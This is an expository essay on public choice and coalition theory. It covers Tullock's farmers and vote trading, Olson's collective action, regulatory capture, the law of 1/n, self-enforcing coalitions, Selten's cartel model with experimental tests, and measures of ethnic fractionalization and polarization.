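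Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, a lawyer and former diplomat, set out the approach in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Economists assume that people pursue their own interests when they buy and sell. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason to assume, as many political theorists had, that the same people pursue the public interest when they vote. In the chapter "Politics and the Economic Nexus" (available on Econlib), they read Madison's examples of debt laws, trade policy and taxes as signs that he agreed with them. They rejected Beard's view that economic motives lead people to act with their class, observing that textile workers and textile firms often lobbied together to keep out Japanese cloth.

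On this view, as on Madison's, a country has a great many interests. But Buchanan and Tullock did not believe that majority voting among those interests would protect people from one another.

### Tullock's hundred farmers

Tullock (1959), in *Problems of Majority Voting*, made the case with an example about roads, and Econlib's *Simple Majority Voting* gives the fuller version from the book. A hundred farmers own similar farms in a township and reach the main highways by local roads, each serving four or five farms. The township repairs a road whenever a majority votes for it, and divides the cost equally among all hundred. If the farmers vote on each road separately and only in their own interest, they never repair anything, because at least ninety-five of them gain nothing from any single repair.

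The farmers could avoid this by voting fairly. Each could decide how good he wants roads in general to be and vote for any repair needed to meet that standard. The township would then keep every road at the standard the middle voter prefers. But Tullock expected fair-minded farmers to notice that a neighbour who votes for repairs to his own road and against all others does better than they do.

Farmers can also trade votes. Suppose that fifty-one of them agree to vote for a $100 repair for each member of their coalition and for nothing else. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning is Tullock's. The bill is $5,100, or $51 for each of the township's 100 farmers. The coalition pays only 51 cents of each dollar it spends, so it will approve repairs worth little more than half their cost. If each repair is worth $60 to the farmer who gets it, every member gains $9 and each of the forty-nine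 outsiders loses $51. In total, the township spends $5,100 on repairs worth $3,060.

This coalition will not last, because the outsiders can win over two of its members by promising them excellent roads. Tullock expected a web of overlapping bargains instead, in which each farmer trades votes with fifty others to get his own road repaired. Every farmer then loses money, because he pays $51 for the repairs he voted for and $49 for the ones he voted against, and gets a repair worth $60. A farmer who refused to trade would do worse still, paying $99 towards other people's repairs and getting none.

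No faction in this township oppresses anyone for long, so the township passes Madison's test. It still wastes money every year, because each bargain leaves out forty-nine people who must help pay for it.

Buchanan and Tullock worked out a smaller case in Econlib's *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*. Three people each own a third of the wealth, and two of them can tax everyone to repair their own roads. They will do it unless a dollar of repairs is worth less than two-thirds of a dollar, because they pay only two-thirds of the tax. The limit falls to three-fifths with five people and to just over half with a hundred. More groups therefore allow slightly worse projects, though most of the difference comes from the first few. The text at the Online Library of Liberty also includes a harsher case. If the majority can put the whole tax on the minority, it will approve anything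 that brings it any benefit, as long as the minority has money left to pay.

Waste and exploitation are different problems. If the two could take the third person's money directly, they would have no reason to spend it on bad roads. This would avoid the waste, but the third person would still lose all the money.

Buchanan and Tullock also saw a benefit in vote trading. They imagined a national referendum on barring Southern Democrats from free radio time, which might pass because many voters would mildly favour it. The same measure would have no chance in Congress, because the members under threat would offer their votes on other questions to anyone who helped them defeat it. A minority that cares intensely about something can protect itself this way if it has votes to trade, but the same trading also lets it charge its roads to everyone else.

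Anthony Downs, whose *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) had influenced Tullock, replied to him in 1961. According to Grandjean's *Gordon Tullock on Majority Voting*, Downs objected that citizens choose between parties offering whole programmes rather than voting on one road at a time, and that a party that leaves most people worse off risks defeat. Downs thought that legislators afraid of defeat might even pass a law requiring every road to be repaired to the same standard.

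Party competition probably prevents the worst bargains, but electing representatives can reduce the share of voters needed to win. Suppose a bare majority of districts controls the legislature, and each of its members looks after only the bare majority who elected him. The winners are then 51 per cent of 51 per cent, or about 26 per cent of the voters. They pay 26 cents of each dollar spent on them, instead of the 51 cents that a bare majority would pay under direct voting.

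### How large a majority a law should need

Buchanan and Tullock thought the farmers should first have asked how many of them must agree before the township can spend anything. To answer that question in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Econlib), they imagined a person who must choose a voting rule before he knows which side he will be on in later disputes.

A person choosing a voting rule faces two costs. The first is the harm he can expect when others outvote him, which falls as the rule requires more people to agree and disappears under unanimity. The second is the time and trouble of reaching agreement, which rises slowly at first and then very steeply. If a proposal needs only half the voters, its supporters can replace anyone who asks too much for his vote, but under unanimity no one can be replaced, so each voter can hold out for the whole gain. Econlib's *The Costs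 of Decision-Making* treats this second cost as the only economic reason to accept anything less than unanimity.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost, and it depends on the subject. The figures in this table are invented.

| Share who must agree | Cost of agreeing | Loss when outvoted on roads | Total for roads | Loss when outvoted on land rights | Total for land rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
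| 10% | 2 | 100 | 102 | 500 | 502 |
| 51% | 10 | 40 | 50 | 300 | 310 |
| 67% | 20 | 20 | **40** | 200 | 220 |
| 90% | 60 | 5 | 65 | 60 | **120** |
| 100% | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Here the person would want a two-thirds rule for road repairs and a 90 per cent rule for changes to land rights, because losing his land would hurt him much more than paying for somebody's road. Buchanan and Tullock gave the real example of zoning boards that need nearly all the neighbours' consent before changing a plot's permitted use.

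With other figures, 51 per cent might be best, but the theory gives it no special standing. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, adds that the model yields a single best majority only under an unstated assumption about the shape of the total-cost curve. Neither cost is easy to measure. The theory therefore explains why someone might want more than a simple majority, but it cannot determine how large that majority should be.

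Downs objected to supermajority rules on democratic grounds. If a law needs two-thirds of the votes, 34 per cent of the voters can block the other 66, so each opponent counts almost as much as two supporters. Like a veto, such a rule also protects existing unjust laws.

Buchanan and Tullock conceded a more serious limit, which is that their reasoning requires people who cannot predict which coalitions they will belong to. They wrote that it has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion if one side can expect to stay together and already has the advantage when people choose the rules. That exception applied to Virginia, where they developed much of the theory at the state university, because the state still used a poll tax to keep poor and Black citizens from voting.

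### Olson on who organises

In Tullock's model, all the farmers bargain equally well. Mancur Olson, an American economist, dropped that assumption in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and reached a result that counts more heavily against Madison's argument.

Olson started from the fact that a group's members share what it wins whether or not they helped to win it. A firm that pays nothing towards a campaign for a tariff still sells at the higher price. A member will pay for the whole campaign alone only if his own share of the gain exceeds the campaign's cost. This means *F* × *V* must be greater than *C*, where *V* is the group's total gain, *F* is his fraction of it, and *C* is the cost of the campaign.

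Suppose a limit on imports would bring four mills $8 million a year, $2 million each, and cost a million households $12 million, or $12 each. A campaign for or against the limit costs $500,000. Any one of the mills would pay for the campaign by itself, since it would gain four times the cost. The households have more at stake in total and could defeat the limit for 50 cents each. But no household would spend $500,000 to save $12, and one household's 50 cents would not change the result. Each does best if the others pay, so the campaign against the limit never starts, and the limit passes and leaves the country $4 million worse off.

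If a hundred mills shared the $8 million, each would gain $80,000 and none would pay for the campaign alone. They would need an association and some way to deal with members who did not pay their share. Olson thought medium-sized groups like this might or might not organise. He thought very large groups would not organise for the common benefit alone, and that those which existed relied on other rewards or penalties. Farm organisations sold their members cheap insurance, medical societies published journals, and unions could make membership a condition of employment.

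This undercuts Madison's claim that a majority will vote down any minority faction. The households in the example vote for a candidate because of taxes, schools or a war, and $12 will not change their choice. Few will find out about the limit, because a single vote almost never decides an election and voters therefore have little reason to study import policy. For the mills, the limit may be the only issue that matters. They can reward a politician who helps them, and he loses almost no votes by helping.

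Sugar is the standard American example. The University of Hawaii textbook chapter *Flaws in the Democratic System of Government* uses it to show how an organised minority, rather than the voter in the middle, can decide policy. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2000 that sugar price supports had cost users of sugar about $1.9 billion in 1998 and brought producers about $1 billion. The cost came to about $7 per American. An earlier GAO report found that 1 per cent of sugar farms received 42 per cent of the growers' benefits.

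Like Madison, Olson thought that large numbers make it hard to act together, though he attributed this to free riding and Madison to distrust. Acting together is much harder for the million than for the four, so Madison's fourth condition, that combining is difficult, holds for majorities but often not for small groups. A larger republic makes this worse. If the import limit cost a state of 10,000 households the same $12 million, each would lose $1,200 and would probably ask why. Spread over a million households, the loss is $12 each, too little for most people to notice.

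Olson overstated the difficulty for large groups. The American civil rights movement had organised great numbers of people who risked their jobs and sometimes their lives, and environmental groups soon recruited millions of members. Olson admitted that his theory worked less well for people moved by ideals. Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988) pointed out that some campaigns cost the same however many people benefit. A larger group is then more likely to include a few rich or committed members who will pay for everyone. The losers are sometimes concentrated too. Sweet makers and soft-drink firms buy a lot of sugar, and they have lobbied against the sugar programme for decades without ending it.

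### What follows once some groups have organised

Buchanan and Tullock expected each group's success at lobbying to encourage others to lobby. In Econlib's *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution* they imagine a government that taxes everyone and provides only general benefits, so nobody has much reason to lobby. Then one industry organises and wins a special favour. Others see that lobbying works and do the same, the government grows, and there is more to lobby for. They thought this would continue until every group had organised. By Olson's reasoning, it would stop earlier, with the large groups still unorganised.

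They also doubted that the pluralists' balance of equally powerful groups would help. If equally powerful groups replace the farmers in the road example, they still vote themselves wasteful projects, and only share the losses more evenly. They put little trust in overlapping membership either. A steelworker buys goods made of steel, but a steel tariff affects his wages far more than his shopping, so he supports it.

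Lobbying itself costs money, as a Cato Institute book review notes in summarising the economists' case against interest groups. Each mill in the example would pay up to $2 million a year for the limit on imports. If the mills spend most of that on lobbyists, they keep very little, and the households still lose $12 million.

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, extended the argument to regulation in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Lowi had described agencies that fell under the control of their clients. Stigler thought the clients usually wanted the regulation in the first place. A subsidy must be shared with every newcomer to the industry, so established firms prefer rules that keep newcomers out. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new airline into the main routes since its creation in 1938.

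Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. He found higher limits where more farms had trucks and where railways mostly carried long-distance freight, for which trucks competed less. A contest between interests would produce this pattern. But a state with many farm trucks also had many voters who wanted heavier trucks, so part of the result fits majority rule just as well.

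The deregulation of airlines and trucking around 1980, which counted against Lowi, also counts against Stigler. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman had already qualified the theory in 1976, arguing that officials want votes as well as industry support, and so give an industry less than it asks for.

### Becker's reply

Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, gave the most optimistic answer in "A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence" (1983). He accepted that groups use politics to take money from one another but argued that the losers resist hardest when a transfer is most wasteful.

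Taxes and subsidies change what people buy and produce, and the resulting waste grows faster than the amount transferred. Suppose the first $100 million for a group of growers costs taxpayers $105 million, and the fifth $100 million costs them $200 million. The growers would spend up to $100 million to get the fifth instalment, but the taxpayers would spend up to twice as much to stop it. The subsidy should therefore stop growing before the waste becomes very large. For the same reason, both sides should prefer the cheapest method of making a given transfer.

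This limits waste much more than it limits transfers. If Becker is right, a powerful group will take money efficiently, like the two neighbours who take the third one's wealth in cash and leave the roads alone. His argument also depends on taxpayers being able to organise. Becker allowed for free riding, and argued that a group's success depends on how well it controls free riding compared with its rivals. But he also concluded that successful groups tend to be small compared with those who pay for them, because a cost spread over many people provokes little resistance from each. So he agreed with Olson on the main point. The sugar programme is also awkward for Becker's argument, since it has survived for decades even though it lost the country about $900 million in 1998 to give producers $1 billion.

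### Olson on a few broad groups

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson returned to the number of groups. He argued that a group's behaviour depends on how much of the damage it does to the economy falls on its own members. If they earn 1 per cent of the national income, they bear about 1 per cent of any loss, so they gain from a policy that brings them $1 million unless it costs the country more than $100 million. If they earn a third of the national income, they stop gaining from the same policy once the cost passes $3 million. Olson called groups with such a large share *encompassing*, and gave the example of the Swedish trade unions, which included most of the country's workers.

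He thought stable countries gradually accumulate narrow groups that slow their growth. Britain had kept its groups for generations and was growing slowly. Dictatorship and defeat had destroyed many such groups in West Germany and Japan, which then grew very fast. But countries rebuilding from ruins tend to grow fast anyway, and Switzerland was rich after more than a century of stability. Virginia Gray and David Lowery (1988) tested the theory on the American states and found little support for it.

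Lars Calmfors and John Driffill (1988) found some evidence for a more complicated pattern in how seventeen industrial countries set wages. Employment did best where national federations bargained for nearly everyone or where workers bargained firm by firm, and worst in between, where unions covered whole industries. A national federation bears the unemployment it causes, and a union at one firm will lose its members' jobs if the firm raises its prices, but an industry's union can pass much of the cost of higher wages on to customers. Later comparisons, with more countries and years, gave this pattern only weak support.

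Adam Smith thought two or three great sects were the most dangerous number, or close to it, while Olson preferred a few large organisations to many small ones, because the two men feared different things. An encompassing group, meaning one that earns much of a society's income, has a reason to avoid shrinking the economy, but that doesn't stop it from robbing outsiders if the robbery wastes little. White southerners under segregation earned most of their region's income, so they were an encompassing group by this measure. A group that broad is also close to a majority, which is what Madison most wanted to avoid.

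### More districts, more spending

In 1981, Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen turned the road example into a prediction about legislatures. They assumed that each district elects one member, that all districts share the taxes equally, and that members approve whatever projects the others ask for. With *n* districts, each pays only 1/*n* of the cost of its own projects, so it will ask for any project worth more than that share to its own people. Other economists named the prediction the *law of 1/n*.

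For example, suppose each project costs $10 million, and a district values its first at $12 million, its second at $6 million, its third at $3 million and its fourth at $1.5 million. Only the first is worth building. A country with one district would build only that. With two districts, each pays $5 million towards any project of its own and asks for two. With five, each pays $2 million and asks for three. With ten, each pays $1 million and asks for all four. But every district also pays for the others' projects, so with ten districts, each pays $40 million in total for projects it values at $22.5 million.

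The early evidence supported the prediction. Thomas Gilligan and John Matsusaka (1995) found that American states with larger upper houses spent more per person, though the size of the lower house made no clear difference. Reza Baqir (2002) found the same for city councils, except in cities where a strong mayor could veto spending. But places with large legislatures may differ in other ways that also raise spending, which weakens such comparisons.

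Later researchers studied places where the law sets the size of a council by population, so that a town just above a threshold has more councillors than an almost identical town just below it. Peter Egger and Marko Koethenbuerger (2010) used such thresholds in Bavaria and found that larger councils spent more. Per Pettersson-Lidbom (2012) used the same method in Finland and Sweden and found that each extra member reduced spending by about half a per cent. This may be because larger councils are better at controlling officials who want bigger budgets. Many of the councillors in these studies represented a party or the whole town, so the number of members is a poor measure of the number of districts.

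The theory is also less certain than the example suggests. More districts can mean more spending, but the evidence does not support a general law. David Primo and James Snyder (2008) showed that more districts can reduce spending, for instance when a project also benefits people in other districts.

### Oppression and extraction

More factions may therefore protect people from majorities but expose them to minorities. The table compares the two effects. The second column repeats the risk from the earlier model of *Federalist* No. 10, in which each group independently wants an oppressive measure with probability 0.3. The other columns give the least a dollar of public spending must be worth to the people who approve it.

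| Number of equal groups | Risk of an oppressive majority | Least worth of a dollar spent by a bare majority | Least worth of a dollar if every group gets what it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 67 cents | 33 cents |
| 5 | 0.163 | 60 cents | 20 cents |
| 11 | 0.078 | 55 cents | 9 cents |
| 51 | 0.0014 | 51 cents | 2 cents |

With fifty-one groups, an oppressive majority almost never forms, but an unopposed group will take a dollar of public money for something worth two cents. The last column shows the worst case, in which nobody ever objects, while the second optimistically assumes that groups never trade votes.

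Madison might have accepted the exchange. Higher sugar prices are a much smaller injury than prison for publishing a religious opinion, and a minority that takes a little from everyone has a reason to take too little to be noticed. But small groups can also take a great deal from individuals. When the law keeps newcomers out of a trade, each person it excludes may lose a livelihood, and people who have not yet entered a trade rarely have an association to represent them.

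Adding more groups would not solve this, because each new one would have the same reason to charge its projects to the rest. Baqir's findings on mayors suggest instead giving a veto to an official who answers to the whole city. The cost of every project falls on people who can vote against the mayor, so he has reason to veto projects that council members would have approved by trading votes.

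## How few is too few: models and experiments on small numbers of rivals

Adam Smith thought that two or three great sects were dangerous and two or three hundred were harmless, but he did not discuss the numbers in between. Since the 1960s, political scientists and economists have tried to fill that gap with *game theory*, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Many of their models drop Madison's assumption that power depends on votes. They give each rival a fixed amount of power, whether from seats, money or soldiers, and predict who will combine against whom.

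### Coalitions no larger than they need to be

The American political scientist William Riker wrote the first book of this kind, *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). Starting from *zero-sum* games, in which some players win what the others lose, he concluded that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*).

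Suppose five equal parties compete for $100 million of public money, and any three can take it. If three share it equally, each gets about $33 million. If they admit a fourth, each gets $25 million, and if all five join, each gets $20 million and no party loses. The members of a coalition that is larger than it needs to be therefore have a reason to drop someone. One of Riker's examples was the Republican party that Madison had helped to build. After its Federalist rivals collapsed, James Monroe won all but one electoral vote in 1820. Four years later, four Republicans ran against one another for the presidency.

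Riker's reasoning is a problem for Madison's third condition, that groups have independent motives. In the numerical example for *Federalist* No. 10, a majority formed only if enough groups happened to want the same measure. When the parties are dividing money, any three of the five have a motive to combine, whatever else they disagree about. Riker's rule also implies that the losing side will be as large as the winners can make it.

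Game theorists had doubts about Riker's book from the start. *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani 2026) reports that Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, advised Princeton University Press not to publish it, calling its outline of the theory "full of misunderstandings and gaps". Martin Shubik, who refereed it for Yale, recommended publication but objected to Riker's reliance on zero-sum games. Butterworth (1971) found a difficulty in Riker's derivation, and later work showed that coalitions of the smallest winning size are certain to form only in a special class of games. Real governments do not follow Riker's size rule closely either. Many European cabinets have included more parties than they needed for a majority, and roughly a third since 1945 have held fewer than half the seats. Riker probably identified a real tendency, but coalition members may also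 value a margin of safety or partners they will need again.

### Why three can hold when two cannot

In Riker's model, the game ends once the winners divide the prize. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, asked what happens if the winners can then do to one another what they did to the losers. They published a later version in 2008 as "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies". They had in mind juntas and politburos, whose members cannot rely on courts or elections to protect them from their colleagues. Slightly simplified, their model has the following rules.

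1. Each member has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows.
2. Any members who together hold more than half of the remaining power can expel the rest at no cost.
3. The expelled get nothing and never return.
4. Those who remain share the prize in proportion to their power, so each prefers fewer and weaker partners.
5. Nobody can make a binding promise to spare a partner later, and everyone looks ahead.

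A *self-enforcing coalition* is one in which no group powerful enough to break it up would gain by doing so. Whether a coalition is self-enforcing depends on what would happen after it broke up, so it is easiest to start with the smallest coalitions.

When rivals have nearly but not exactly equal power, any group with more than half the total can expel the rest. Two rivals cannot last, because the slightly stronger one expels the other. Three can last. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of those two would then be expelled by the stronger, so he refuses. Four fall to three, because any three of them have about three-quarters of the power and know that they will be safe together afterwards. Five and six also fall to three. Seven can last, because three of the seven no longer have a majority, and any group of four, five or six would itself fall to three, so the members who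 would be expelled next refuse to take part. The next stable numbers are fifteen and thirty-one, each one less than a power of two.

The prediction matches Voltaire's view that two rivals are dangerous, but not the view of Smith, who grouped three with two. It also means that adding rivals does not always make them safer. Six are worse off than three, because half of the six lose everything, and a group of fifty-one shrinks to thirty-one.

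The threshold for expulsion matters too. The table shows how many of a group of nearly equal rivals remain at three different thresholds.

| Share of power needed to expel the rest | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 4 rivals | 5 rivals | 6 rivals | 7 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| More than 60% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| More than 70% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

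Raising the share of power needed to expel a rival from 50 per cent to 60 can make a group of three less safe. At 50 per cent, all three stay because no two would be safe from each other once the third was gone. At 60 per cent, two partners are safe from each other, since neither has 60 per cent of their joint power, so they can expel the third. Only a rule that requires everyone's consent protects every member of a group of any size, and it does so by giving each a veto.

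Binding promises have the same effect as the 60 per cent threshold. If two of the three could bind themselves to spare each other, they would expel the third and keep his share. In the model they cannot, and Myerson (2008) gives a reason in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, which is that leaders are tempted to deny burdensome debts to the people who put them in power. His solution is for a leader to organise his supporters into a court that can remove him if he cheats one of them. Such a court makes the ruling group's members safer but, as with the three rivals, it may also make them readier to exclude others.

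### When strength is a disadvantage

Nearly equal rivals are a special case. In one example from Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, four members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so expelling anyone takes more than 11. The three weaker members have 12 between them and expel the strongest. They are then safe from each other, because none of them has more than half of 12, and if two expelled the third, the stronger of the two could then expel the other. None of them will side with the strongest member instead, because even in a coalition with the members who have 4 and 5, he would hold 10 of 19 and could expel them both.

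If the strongest member had 13 instead of 10, he would hold more than half of the total and rule alone. If he could reduce his power to 4.5, he would keep his place, and the others would expel the member with 5. So he would be better off with about a third more power or with less than half as much. *Too Big to Prevail* tested a related idea in the laboratory and confirmed that a player can suffer from being too strong when players can renegotiate the division of a prize after forming a coalition.

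Self-enforcing coalitions are also fragile, because an accident can change the number of members. If one of seven equal rivals dies, the other six shrink to three, and if one of three dies, the other two fight until one is left. The alliance of Caesar, Pompey and Crassus, who shared power in the 50s BC, fits this pattern. Crassus died fighting the Parthians in 53, and four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war with each other. A similar alliance between Octavian, Lepidus and Mark Antony does not fit. Octavian removed Lepidus in 36 BC, Antony did not stop him, and Octavian then defeated Antony. Antony either did not look ahead or had no good way to help Lepidus.

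Laboratory subjects often fail to look ahead too. In one experiment, 132 students in Hawaii played the game repeatedly for small sums, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. The model predicts that all three players will stay together every time, but they did so in about 30 per cent of the early games and 40 per cent of the later ones. In the first few games, a single player took everything at least half the time. When the middle player accepted a partnership proposed by the weakest, he then expelled the weakest in 79 per cent of cases. The students improved with practice, but a junta member who fails to look ahead seldom gets a second chance.

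The assumption that the expelled never return is realistic for a purge but not for most politics. If a defeated rival keeps his power, the weaker partner in a pair can call him back when the stronger partner becomes a threat. Coalitions then tend to shift instead of settling, like the farmers' bargains in Tullock's township. *Rational Instability in the Natural Coalition Forming* (2012) gives the long three-way rivalry of England, Spain and France as an example, and concludes that a stable arrangement becomes harder to reach as the number of parties and the links between them grow. Expelling a rival also usually harms those who do it, so a rival who can do great damage before he falls may be safe even if the others together are stronger.

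### A ruler who abuses one group at a time

The rivals so far have been equals, but citizens who must act together to defend themselves against a ruler face a different problem. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modeled this problem as a game with a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler decides whether to abuse both groups, one of them or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. The ruler falls if both groups resist and survives otherwise.

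Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler abuses two groups that each start with 10 units. The abuse takes 4 from each group unless both resist, and resisting takes 1 from any group that tries it. If both resist, the ruler falls and each group is left with 9. If neither resists, each is left with 6, and a group that resists alone is left with 5. Each group should therefore resist only if it expects the other to. Both can remain oppressed because neither is sure the other will resist.

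The ruler does better to abuse A alone. B then has 10 if it keeps quiet and 9 if it helps A resist, so it keeps quiet. A knows this and does not resist either. The ruler can secure B's support by giving it 1 of the 4 he took from A, which leaves B with 11 and a reason to defend him. Adding more groups does not obviously prevent this kind of divide and rule, because the ruler need only give a share to enough of them to leave the others too weak to resist.

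B might still help A if it expected to need A's help later. Giving up 1 now to avoid losing 4 later is worthwhile if B thinks the chance that it will be the next victim is more than one in four, and trusts A to help in return. When three rivals are equal, the same fear stops two of them from attacking the third, because they know that one of them would be next. But the danger to the weaker attacker is certain and immediate, while B's is only possible, and a ruler can remove B's fear by always choosing the same victim. Groups that are sure they will never be in A's position, as white southerners were under segregation, have no selfish reason to help.

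Weingast concluded that limits on a government last only if its officials have an interest in respecting them, and that citizens will struggle to organise the necessary threat without some way to coordinate. A constitution can help by stating in advance which acts all groups will treat as abuse. He illustrated this with England in the 1680s. Charles II moved against the Whigs, one of the two main parties, with support from the other, the Tories. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories too, and leaders of both parties joined to replace him with William of Orange. The Bill of Rights of 1689 recorded some of the limits they had agreed on. But the parties united only after a king had attacked both, and a more careful king would have avoided doing so.

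Dragu and Polborn applied a similar idea inside the government. A ruler needs administrators to carry out abuses, and each administrator has to guess whether the others will take part. If they all know which orders the law forbids, and know that the others know it too, refusing becomes less risky. In their model, human-rights laws have an effect even where no court enforces them, as long as the ruler needs many people's cooperation. It is less clear how citizens or officials come to share such expectations where they have never had them. Hadfield and Weingast concluded in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) that social scientists still could not explain how legal order arises.

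### Four firms, six firms and the laboratory

Economists have studied small numbers of rivals most closely in markets. A few sellers can agree to produce less, which raises the price, and share a monopoly's profit. But each seller would like the others to produce less while it sells as much as it likes, which is much the same difficulty the mills face in Olson's theory.

In *A simple model of imperfect competition*, the German economist Selten (1973) looked for the number of firms at which this agreement breaks down. As he later described the model in his Nobel lecture, firms first decide whether to join cartel bargaining, those that join can agree on binding quotas, and then every firm decides how much to produce. All firms have the same costs, and the price falls steadily as total output rises.

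A simplified version of the calculation shows where the limit comes from. In the table, the profit a monopoly would make is 100.

| Number of firms | Profit of each if all join | Profit of one that stays out while the rest join | Profit of each with no cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 11 |
| 6 | 17 | 25 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 3 |

The firm that stays out profits from the higher price without cutting its own output. It earns 25 however many firms there are, but a member's share of the cartel's profit falls as more join. With three firms, every firm prefers to join. With four, a firm earns the same either way if all the others join, but joining is safer because if only two others join, the firm earns about 17 inside the cartel and 11 outside. With five or more, a firm does better outside if it expects all the others to join, so the full cartel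 fails even though it would pay everyone much more than competition. Selten's fuller analysis allows for cartels that only some firms join, and reaches the result in his subtitle, "where 4 are few and 6 are many".

Selten presented this as a result of the theory, whereas earlier work had assumed it. But the exact numbers depend on his assumptions, above all that the firms can bind themselves to quotas. Cartel agreements are illegal in most countries, so courts there will not enforce them.

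Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, tested what happens without binding agreements. Participants played firms in markets of two, three, four or five, and chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds against the same rivals, without talking to them. Each market had an equilibrium output, at which no firm would gain by changing its own production alone. Two perfectly colluding firms would together produce 75 per cent of that amount, and four would produce about 63 per cent. Some pairs colluded. Groups of three usually ended near the equilibrium. Groups of four and five did not collude, and often produced more than the equilibrium output, which lowered their profits further.

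Other experiments have mostly produced similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several of them. Roux and Thöni (2015) again found more collusion with two firms than with four. Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found that collusion increased as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable among participants who were managers rather than students.

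Twenty-five rounds may be too few for people to learn to cooperate. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth therefore ran markets for 1,200 rounds, following an earlier experiment in which competitive markets had slowly become collusive. Their two-firm markets also slowly became collusive. None of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets stayed above the equilibrium throughout.

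Going from two rivals to four thus seems to matter a good deal when they cannot talk, but less when they can. Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann (2012) let participants discuss prices in markets of two to eight firms, and talking raised profits at every size, most in the middle of the range. Participants who had talked also kept colluding after the experimenters stopped the conversation. Madison's fourth condition, that combining is difficult, therefore affects how many rivals are enough. Four may be enough if they must guess one another's intentions but too few if they can meet and agree.

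### People outside the balance

Cooperation among a few rivals can be good for them and bad for others. A member of a junta is safer if the others keep to their arrangement, but a firm's customers are better off if the firms fail to agree. In Selten's market, four competing firms charge a price that exceeds cost by one-fifth of the gap between cost and the most any buyer would pay. If the four form a cartel, the price exceeds cost by half that gap. Customers pay this higher price even if the cartel is stable and fair to its members.

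In the model of self-enforcing coalitions, people with no power do not affect the result, so adding a million of them to any case in the table of thresholds leaves the same number of rivals. Seven rivals who are secure against one another can tax, conscript or imprison everyone else, and none of the seven has a reason to object unless the treatment of outsiders also shifts power among the seven. The 1787 bargain over slave imports was stable in this way and lasted its full term.

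Rulers who need only a few supporters also have less reason to provide anything that everyone can use. Suppose a government has $100 million and can either divide it among the supporters it needs or spend it on clean water worth $50 to each person. If it needs 100 supporters, it can pay each of them $1 million, and they will all prefer the money. If it needs ten million, it can pay each only $10, and they will all prefer the water. The government chooses the water only if it needs more than two million supporters, so going from three rulers to seven makes almost no difference. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) extends a well-known model of this kind and reaches the usual conclusion that autocracies tend to rely on private benefits for the few people who keep them in power, while democracies tend to offer public goods.

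Outsiders do better if they have even a little power and can use it together. Suppose three rivals have powers of 29, 30 and 31, and a union that can stop the railways has 10. Without the union, none of the three is expelled. If the union can join a coalition, it can combine with the two weaker rivals to expel the strongest. Those two prefer the union as a partner because it takes a smaller share than the strongest rival would, and the new coalition is self-enforcing. The union gets its place only because it can act as one body. If the same tenth of the power is scattered among a million workers who cannot organise, the rivals have no one to bargain with on the workers' behalf.

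## Evidence from divided societies and from referendums, from 1997

Researchers can compare countries that have two large ethnic groups with countries that have dozens of small ones to check whether having many groups makes a country safer. They have mostly counted civil wars, because there is no agreed way to count acts of tyranny. But a majority can oppress a minority for generations without a civil war if the minority is too weak to fight, as white southerners oppressed Black southerners under segregation. American referendums on minority rights come closer to what Madison feared, because a majority votes directly on what a minority may do.

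### Two ways to measure division

The usual measure is the *fractionalization index*, which is the probability that two people picked at random from a country belong to different groups. It equals one minus the sum of the squares of each group's share of the population, so a country split 60 to 40 scores 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. The index rises whenever a group splits into smaller ones. A test of whether war becomes steadily more or less likely as the index rises can show danger increasing or decreasing with the number of groups, but it can't show a peak at two or three, where Adam Smith thought the danger from sects was greatest.

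The economists Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (2005), preferred to measure how close a country is to an even split between two groups. To calculate their *polarization index*, they multiplied the square of each group's share by the share of everyone outside the group, added the results and multiplied the total by four. Squaring the shares gives large groups more weight, and multiplying by four makes the highest possible score 1. The country split 60 to 40 scores 4 × (0.36 × 0.4 + 0.16 × 0.6) = 0.96.

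If a country has *n* groups of equal size, fractionalization is 1 − 1/*n* and polarization is 4(*n* − 1)/*n*².

| Number of equal groups | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 51 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

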